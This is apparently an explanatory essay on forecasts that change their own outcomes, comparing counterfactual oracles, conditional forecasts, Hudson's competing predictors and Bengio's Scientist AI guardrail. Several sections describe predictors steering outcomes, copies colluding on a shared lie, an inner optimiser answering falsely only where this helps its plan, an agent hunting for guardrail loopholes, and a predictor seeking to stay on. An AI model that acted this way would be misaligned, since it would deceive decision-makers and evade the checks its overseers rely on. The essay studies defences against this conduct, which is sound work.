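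It is hard even to define which influences a model should ignore. Suppose developers describe each bank to a model twice, once saying that depositors will read its forecast and once saying that they won't, and penalise any difference between the two answers. This might teach the model to ignore its forecast's effect on readers. But the model could still consider how depositors would react to a newspaper that guesses the forecast before publication, or to a rival model that tends to give the same answer. The developers could extend the penalty to anything that depends on forecasts like the model's own, but then the model couldn't take into account that another forecaster had just frightened the depositors, which a competent forecast of the bank should do.

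Hubinger and colleagues consider specifying how the predictor reasons about its choices. A predictor that considered only what its answer causes would ignore its similarity to other models. A stricter version would also ignore effects that pass through people's reactions. But they think it would be extremely difficult to control which way of reasoning a model learns, and they aren't sure the idea applies to predictors at all.

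Another approach is to make a predictor unaware that it exists. Rubi and Johannes think this would produce consequence-blindness, but developers would have to find and remove the model's knowledge of itself, or censor its training data very thoroughly. The model might be able to infer what it is just from the fact that machines can make predictions.

A counterfactual oracle can keep this knowledge, which makes it easier to train but leaves a safety gap. Rubi and Johannes compare the oracle to a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may choose an answer that impresses their friends in the real world. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out only by assuming that the oracle pursues nothing except its reward. Bengio and colleagues instead place their main requirement on the training process, and have separate software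 choose among accurate forecasts by audited criteria.

### Forecasting each possible reaction

A forecast often affects an event through something that people can observe, such as the run in the bank example. Suppose the bank fails 95% of the time if there is a run and 20% of the time if there isn't, and that without any forecast a run starts about 13% of the time. Together, these numbers give the same 30% chance of failure as before. A forecaster can publish "95% with a run, 20% without one", and both numbers remain correct however depositors react.

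Boeken and colleagues study when conditional forecasts can be accurate. In their simplified example, officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the cases. No unconditional forecast can be accurate, because a high one prevents the cases and a low one allows them. But the conditional forecast "certain without distancing, impossible with it" is accurate. They prove that if we know only which variables may affect which, an accurate conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the condition blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome. In the bank example, a second path would be open if lenders read the forecast and cut off credit without any run, and the 20% would then be wrong. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that assuming no such path exists may be hard to justify.

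When the condition blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome, retraining becomes much safer. A model that forecasts only the bank's overall chance of failure can go from 30% to 95% after one round of retraining. Given enough data on banks with and without runs, a model trained separately on each group learns in the first round that the chance of failure is 95% with a run and 20% without one, and later rounds don't change these forecasts.

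The forecaster would still score better if there were a run. Under Brier's rule, the expected penalty for honest forecasts is 0.16 without a run and 0.0475 with one. The forecaster might start a run by predicting that the bank will probably fail even without one, and nobody could test that prediction after the run.

The impossibility result of Boeken and colleagues also covers false forecasts about the condition that does occur. Suppose one project has a 50% chance of success and another has 10%, and a manager picks the second only if its forecast is exactly 20%. Honest forecasts lead the manager to pick the first project, which gives the forecaster an expected penalty of 0.25. Falsely forecasting 20% for the second project gets it picked and lowers the expected penalty to 0.10. The proof depends on a reader who responds to forecasts in this odd way.

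Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions. One is for a reader who always takes the option with the best forecast. The deployer rewards the forecaster according to how well the reader does, plus a small bonus for accuracy. In the earlier example, the options had a 50% and a 25% chance of success. If success counts as 1, the bonus must be too small to outweigh the difference of 0.25 between them, and 0.2 × (1 − Brier penalty) is small enough. Honest forecasts then receive an average reward of 0.65. Falsely giving the first option 20% makes the reader take the second, which lowers the average reward to about 0.41. This works, but the deployer has to put a value on each outcome, and the forecaster's reward now depends on which one occurs.

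The other solution is to subtract an estimate of how unpredictable the outcomes were, as in the repeated bank forecasts discussed earlier. For conditional forecasts, the deployer needs at least two outcomes for each condition that occurs. The forecaster then gains nothing from a bank run, but it still receives no penalty for a false forecast about a condition that never occurs.

In an older method, the deployer sometimes chooses at random, so every option has a chance of being tested. The deployer then divides the forecast's score by the probability of choosing that option, so a forecast for an option taken 5% of the time counts twenty times as much when tested. The expected penalty for a lie then no longer depends on which option the lie promotes. Hudson objects that people may be unwilling to take a terrible option even occasionally, and that very small probabilities require enormous amounts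 of data.

### Making predictors compete

Hudson's proposal uses two or more predictors that each give a forecast for every option. The decision-maker compares the options by their most favourable forecasts and chooses the one that looks best. Each predictor's final score is its accuracy score for the chosen option minus the average accuracy score of the others, so the final scores add up to zero. Steering towards a predictable option would improve every predictor's accuracy equally, so none would gain from it.

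In the choice between 50% and 25%, a single forecaster does better by falsely giving the first option 20%. If two competing predictors both give this false forecast, the decision-maker takes the second option and both predictors score zero. If one of them switches to the accurate 50%, the decision-maker takes the first option. The expected Brier penalty is then 0.25 for the accurate predictor and 0.34 for the other, so the accurate one gains 0.09 and the other loses 0.09. Either predictor therefore has an incentive to switch to the accurate forecast.

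Hudson's main theorem concerns equilibria, which are sets of forecasts where no predictor can do better by changing only its own forecast. If at least two predictors know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium they all report honestly on the option that is actually best for the decision-maker, and the decision-maker chooses it. They have no incentive to lie about the other options, but small errors in those forecasts may go unpenalised.

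Hudson also proves that any scoring method that gives this guarantee, and that treats all options, outcomes and predictors alike, must be zero-sum. Developers therefore can't expect ordinary accuracy training to provide the guarantee.

The options also need to be detailed enough that the predictor can't influence choices they leave open. In Hudson's example, a professor asks only which restaurant to choose. The predictor could still influence the choice of dish, for instance by forecasting a disappointing meal so that the professor orders something cheap. Including every dish makes the list of options long, but Hudson shows that the decision-maker can repeatedly split it in half, so 1,000 options take about ten comparisons.

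Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Each forecast therefore contained 64 probabilities, one for each outcome under each action. To encourage steering, Hudson let the training take account of how forecasts changed the choice of action. Without competition, the models became very accurate about the action taken. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose early on but then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

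In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Competition against an identical copy reduced the steering about as well as a simpler change, leaving the forecast's effect on the choice out of training. Competition between two slightly different versions of a model removed the steering faster and more completely. Developers who control how training handles the effects of forecasts may therefore get much of the benefit of competition from the simpler change. The results also held with the Brier scoring rule and with more than two predictors, but the experiments used no real-world data.

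Cooperation between the predictors would weaken the guarantee. Hudson proves a version of it for groups that coordinate to raise their scores, provided the decision-maker averages the forecasts and has suitably consistent preferences. But two predictors that lie together score zero, the same as if both were honest. Their only incentive not to lie is that each could score higher by breaking the agreement. If both had some other reason to want the second option, and trusted each other, they could promote it without lowering their scores. Copies of one model might be especially likely to share such a goal and to expect each other to cooperate.

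One honest, independent predictor would make this collusion much harder. Its forecast of 50% for the first option would defeat the shared lie of 20%. The colluders could still get the second option chosen by claiming it had a 60% chance, but they would then lose points to the honest predictor. Competition therefore protects the decision-maker from predictors that aim for high scores. It protects against predictors with a shared goal only if they value that goal less than the points, or if they can't rely on everyone to join in.

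### Comparing the remedies

The table shows what each remedy would tell someone who asked about the first bank.

| Remedy | Answer | Main assumptions | Influence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | 30% | Nobody asks again, and the oracle pursues only its reward | Readers' reactions, and other oracles' forecasts |
| Past or AI-free world | An estimate for a past or imaginary bank | The model accepts a history it knows is false, or one that ends before it exists | Similar predictors inside the predicted world |
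| Fixed replacement forecast | 20% or 95% | Someone chooses a sensible replacement | The replacement can decide the outcome |
| Range set by a rule | 30% to 95% | The oracle can estimate reactions to answers it never gives | Readers' reactions to the range |
| Consequence-blind training | 30% | Developers can define and train the property | Readers' reactions |
| Conditional forecast | 95% with a run, 20% without | The run is the only path from forecast to failure | Whether a run happens, and the score's preference for one |
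| Competing predictors | A chance of failure for each action a regulator could take | The predictors know the true chances and don't collude | Details the list of actions leaves out, and a shared outside goal |

None of these methods would help a depositor much. The counterfactual oracle and the consequence-blind predictor both give 30%, and publishing that number starts the run. The conditional forecast stays true but doesn't predict whether other depositors will panic.

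A regulator who can act has better options. Two competing predictors could forecast the bank's chance of failure with and without a deposit guarantee, and the regulator could keep both forecasts confidential until after deciding whether to offer the guarantee. Depositors would then react to the guarantee and not to the forecasts. This would fail if the forecasts leaked, or if depositors inferred them from the regulator's decision.

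## The Scientist AI argument that a predictor can be trained without a stake in outcomes

Most of the remedies above change the question, the score or the number of forecasters. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose changing the whole training process, so that it never favours a predictor because of what its forecasts bring about. They call the result a disinterested predictor, and it is the core of the Scientist AI, which LawZero is developing under Bengio, its scientific director. The design also aims to stop a predictor from picking up goals from the people whose writing it learns from. Bengio and colleagues present it as a set of requirements with a mathematical safety argument, not as a finished system.

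### From raw text to a published forecast

A base model learns to continue whatever people write, including their lies. The Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, but software would first rewrite each source as a true statement. If a Flat Earth Society web page claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the software would record only that the society made this claim in 2025. Bengio and colleagues call such a record, which includes the author, place and date, a communication act. Most sources would become communication acts by default, with a separate factual form reserved for direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements.

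The predictor receives a statement and some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior obtained by updating a broad prior over causal models of the world on all the records. The prior gives shorter models more weight. Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate it. The training objective, J, reaches its minimum of zero only if the network agrees with the posterior on every question. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it reports what the prior and the data support, even if the resulting answer is wrong.

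Suppose a newspaper asks about the first invented bank, where any forecast of 25% or more starts a run.

1. The records include a letter in which the bank's chairman wrote that its reserves are ample.
2. A learned component called the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might explain the records. It has to include "the bank's reserves are ample", because somebody claimed this. It might add "the chairman wants to calm depositors".
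3. The predictor judges these statements. Suppose it gives a 75% chance that the reserves are ample, and a chance of failure of 10% if they are and 90% if they aren't. Together these give 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 30%. The full system would average over several sets of proposed statements.
4. Code outside the predictor, called the scaffold, asks what would happen if it published particular numbers. The predictor answers that publishing 30% would raise the chance of failure to 95%. Only 20% and 95% would be accurate once published.
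5. The guardrail, a check within the scaffold, asks the same predictor how much each number would raise the odds of a harm that the designers have named, compared with publishing nothing. If the harm is the bank's failure, publishing 95% multiplies the odds by about 44, and publishing 20% lowers them. The scaffold publishes 20%.

The bank will probably survive, and the newspaper's readers get an accurate number. Few of the other remedies achieve both, and unlike a counterfactual oracle, the system doesn't have to hide any answers during training. But the result depends on the predictor correctly estimating how depositors would react to each number.

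If every accurate forecast about a bank would start a run, the guardrail would withhold them all. Readers who knew this might take silence as a warning and start the run themselves. The predictor is supposed to allow for that reaction too, but the safety analysis assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues say that situations where silence is also risky need separate analysis.

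### What consequence-invariant training forbids

Consequence-invariant training never rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of deploying its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on live forecasts, choosing between saved versions of a model by their accuracy after deployment, and rewarding a predictor even for effects that everyone would welcome.

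The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. If the scaffold queries the predictor about what will happen to the bank after a published forecast of 30%, training can penalise the answer "30%" because the posterior probability is 95%, but it must not penalise the predictor because a real bank failed.

Training on a fixed corpus avoids live rewards, but it doesn't determine what a model will do once people read its forecasts. The Scientist AI partly addresses this by treating a published forecast as an intervention, an event that someone sets from outside and can change only the future. The predictor has to answer explicit questions about such interventions. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which a forecast affects the outcome and adding the results to the training data.

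They also define consequence-invariance mathematically, using a symmetry. The symmetry swaps futures that were equally likely beforehand, such as heads and tails in every future coin toss, and leaves the past unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if the swap doesn't affect it, meaning that each possible change to a predictor is exactly as likely as the swapped change to the swapped predictor.

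In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and publishing any forecast between 25% and 75% for "up" makes that the true probability. A predictor could drive the number to 10 by forecasting 75% whenever it is lower and 25% whenever it is higher, and every forecast would be accurate. A symmetric predictor can't do this, because an upward pull at −5 would require an equal downward pull at 5. But it could still hold the number near zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

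That exception matters for the goals people fear most. A system trying to move the number to 10 and one trying to move it to −10 would both benefit from staying on. Exchanging up and down doesn't affect whether a system stays on, so this symmetry doesn't protect against a predictor that tries to stay on. The requirement also applies to the training process rather than to each predictor it produces, so a process that produced equal numbers of predictors steering towards 10 and towards −10 could satisfy it.

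Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical requirement is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the plain-language ban needs more work. They suggest fitting explanations to past records and using stop-gradients to keep errors about the future from changing those explanations, but they haven't shown that this meets the mathematical requirement.

### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

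The safety argument concerns harms that require many coordinated errors, such as an AI gradually escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the probability of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with deploying a system that never answers.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a predictor that checks each reply from a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 initially healthy users, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, or 10,000 wrong judgements in total. If 1% of predictors with about the same loss would make any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

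Even a rare outcome can be likely if training rewards it. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares dangerous predictors to winning strategies in Go. If only one move in 100 is good and a player must make 100 good moves, random play succeeds with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Yet Go programs reliably find winning strategies because their training rewards winning. The argument therefore also requires consequence-invariance, which removes any reward for causing the harm.

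To combine these ideas, Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into narrow bands, each containing predictors with about the same value of J. They then define two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks' parameters are random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share in any band.

After any amount of training, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. Averaging over the bands gives the main theorem:

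P(dangerous) = Σ P(band) × P(dangerous | band) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The table shows what this means for some invented values.

| R_shell | C_bad | Limit on the chance of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 1,000 | One in a billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 10 billion | 1% |
| 10⁻¹² | 10 trillion | None, because the product is 10 |
| 1% | 1 | 1% |
| 1% | 200 | None, because the product is 2 |

When the product is above one, the theorem gives no information about how likely a dangerous predictor is, since no probability can exceed one. In the third row, dangerous predictors are as rare at the start as in the first, but the theorem doesn't rule out that training almost always finds one.

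### Whether the two factors are small

The inequality follows in a few lines from the definitions, so the argument depends on the size of the factors. Bengio and colleagues say neither factor can be computed directly. They propose searching for dangerous predictors among many trained networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though the claim could still be false if the search found none.

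In an April 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialised network could do only by incredible luck. This makes the comparison sound safer than it is, because the theorem compares a trained predictor only with random networks that happen to have about the same loss. When the loss is low, these are the extremely rare random networks that already predict well, and they might be very capable.

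The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ also assumes that errors are independent, but a network uses the same parameters for all its answers, so its errors can be correlated. Suppose one predictor in a million has a flaw that makes it overlook gradual manipulation. If that flaw led it to approve all 10,000 harmful replies, R_shell would be at least one in a million. With a C_bad of 10,000, the limit would then be no better than 1%. Bengio and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't assume independence, and that dangerous predictors could be much less rare if dangerous errors lie in directions where the loss hardly changes.

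The argument resembles the counting argument for hidden agendas, though it reaches the opposite conclusion, and it has a similar weakness. Training can reliably produce something that is very rare among the possibilities, even without a direct signal for it. The network in the addition experiment described earlier learned to add, although almost every function that fitted its training problems would have failed on new ones. Training's bias was helpful in that case, but nobody has shown that training has no similar bias towards dangerous predictors.

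There are also reasons to think C_bad could be small, though they don't establish its value. The design requires training to include questions about harm, so a predictor that generally underestimated harm would have a higher loss, and training would tend to correct it. To avoid this correction, an inner optimiser would have to give false answers only where they helped its plan.

Even perfect training would produce a safe system only if the posterior were safe behind the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues state this as a separate assumption because many small risks can add up. Suppose the odds of a harm start at one in a million, and each published answer raises them by 1% of their current value. After 1,000 answers, the chance of harm is about 2%, although a guardrail that checked each answer separately might have approved them all.

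The posterior could also be wrong about what is harmful. It resembles the ideal predictors that might give weight to the hypothesis that simulators choose their data. Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior containing a malicious agent would predict harm from that agent, which would make the guardrail more cautious. This reply works for a criminal or a rogue AI within the predicted world, but less well for simulators, because the simulator hypothesis could imply that a harmful action would be harmless. This error wouldn't count as danger under the theorem, which measures harm by the posterior's own probabilities.

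### Who chooses between accurate forecasts

The designers can easily agree that the bank's failure is the harm to avoid, but harm is harder to define in an election. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that voters might trust an AI so much that they elect whichever candidate it predicts, so that either forecast would be accurate. The scaffold could publish the name of the candidate it expects to do less harm, but then whoever defined harm would have helped to choose the winner. If the designers instead counted any forecast that decides an election as a harm, the scaffold would publish neither name.

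Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria for such choices. They leave the definition of harm to the system's human designers. In the interview, Bengio said that society should decide how much risk the guardrail allows. Until some institution makes that decision, whoever runs the scaffold will in practice make it.

A written rule is still an improvement over a preference hidden inside a network, because people can read the rule and object to it. But an auditor can check whether the scaffold followed the rule more easily than whether the predictor's estimates were right, because only one forecast gets published and nobody sees what effect the rejected one would have had.

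If no accurate forecast exists, the scaffold may publish the one that comes closest. For the bank that a government rescues whenever the forecast is at least 50%, the closest forecast is 50%. That is still wrong by 40 percentage points, so publishing nothing would mislead readers less.

### When earlier forecasts enter the training data

Each training run uses a fixed set of records, so the results of a live forecast can't affect the run that produced the forecaster. A later run may include those results as ordinary observations. Suppose the scaffold published a 20% forecast of failure for each of 100 banks like the first, and 20 of them failed. If the records leave out the forecasts, the next predictor may learn that such banks fail 20% of the time whether or not a forecast is published. If the records include the forecasts, it can learn how depositors react to a 20% forecast.

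This is better than ordinary retraining, which doesn't separate a bank's condition from the effect of the forecast. But the guardrail blocked the 95% forecast, so the new records don't show what publishing it would have caused. The system has to keep relying on an estimate of that effect, which can't be tested while the forecast is withheld.

The ban on selecting by consequences also has to hold between training runs. Bengio and colleagues exclude any process in which results after deployment influence which future predictors developers select. Customers would probably want to see how a Scientist AI had performed after deployment, but a company that built several and kept the one with the best record would break this rule, even if each training run had followed it.

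### Claims, facts and knowledge that stays hidden

The proposal also lacks a finished algorithm for separating claims from facts. Bengio and colleagues specify only what the rewriting software must achieve. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small percentage of errors in deciding what counts as a fact would matter little. He said the verified facts are mainly meant to teach the predictor a form of statement about how the world is, which users can then apply to other subjects.

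Most of the verified facts would come from mathematics, computing and science, whereas many important questions concern people and politics. The Explainer is meant to address this mismatch, because it must assess whether each claim is true even when no record settles the matter. But the predictor might learn to treat "X is true" as meaning "careful people would accept X", because the two have the same truth value in nearly every verified case.

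Bengio and colleagues reply that a wrong meaning would fit the data less well across translations, contradictions and measurements, so training would favour the right one. This argument is convincing for questions with many independent kinds of evidence, but less convincing where careful people share the same mistake. In his 2025 talk, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that meanings might drift, and he suggested testing for it. One test would compare the predictor's answers to "X is true" and "someone said X" for many different claims.

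A predictor might also contain information that its answers leave out. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge." The Explainer helps because it produces reasons in ordinary language, and the predictor has to assign each one a probability. Bengio and colleagues admit that a network could still contain information that it never puts into words. Bengio argues that this is tolerable for safety because he expects the predictor's confident answers to be trustworthy with enough data and computing power, and the guardrail can block an action when the prediction is uncertain.

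That assurance covers typical questions, but after finite training the predictor can still be confidently wrong on rare ones. An AI agent that needed the guardrail's approval would have a reason to look for those questions. Bengio acknowledged in the interview that a clever agent trained separately might find such loopholes. He hopes to avoid this by training the agent and the guardrail as one network, and by restraining the agent wherever the guardrail is uncertain.

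The theorem doesn't cover agents built on the predictor, which Bengio and colleagues leave to later work along with interactions between several predictors. They also exclude deliberate misuse and honest mistakes. Leaving out agents is a serious limit because a user can turn a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying it out. Lu and Bengio therefore treat the predictor as one layer of protection among several. If an agent proposed a software patch, for example, the predictor would estimate whether the patch might interrupt an essential service, and independent checks and access controls would provide further protection.

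### Cost and timing

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". In the theory, training towards the posterior serves both. But the system is less useful to users whenever the guardrail withholds an answer, and the accuracy results hold only in the limit of enough data and computing power. LawZero also says the safety case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee.

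The theorem assumes that developers train the predictor from scratch. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that adapting an existing language model would be much cheaper but would lose the guarantee. He said LawZero planned to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. It would also adapt a larger base model and measure whether deception declines as training continues.

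In early experiments, most of the openly available models that LawZero tried did worse on standard tests after a little further training, whatever the training data. Bengio suspected that their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests. A drop in scores after Scientist AI training would therefore not show that the method had made a model less capable. In July, LawZero still described the experiments for testing the paper's assumptions as proposals.

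By April, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for hundreds of millions more. Bengio estimated that a full-scale model would cost billions. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice and that they think it may arrive too late to matter because leading AI systems are improving so quickly.

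To address the problem of timing, Bengio proposes building the guardrail first and adding it to the agents that companies already have. He thinks it could need less computing power than a general predictor because it specialises in harm, although he agreed that an agent might outwit a guardrail weaker than itself. Adapting an existing model would be the fastest way to build a guardrail, but the theorem wouldn't apply to one built that way.
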